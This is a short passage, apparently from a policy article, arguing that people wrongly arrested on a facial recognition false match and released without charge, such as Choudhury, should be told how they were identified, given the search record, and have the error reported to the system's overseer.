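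Disclosure in court does not help someone police release without charge, because there is no prosecution file to disclose. Choudhury's case, for example, ended at the police station. A force that discovers a false match should tell the person that facial recognition led to the arrest, give them the search record and report the mistake to whoever oversees the system.
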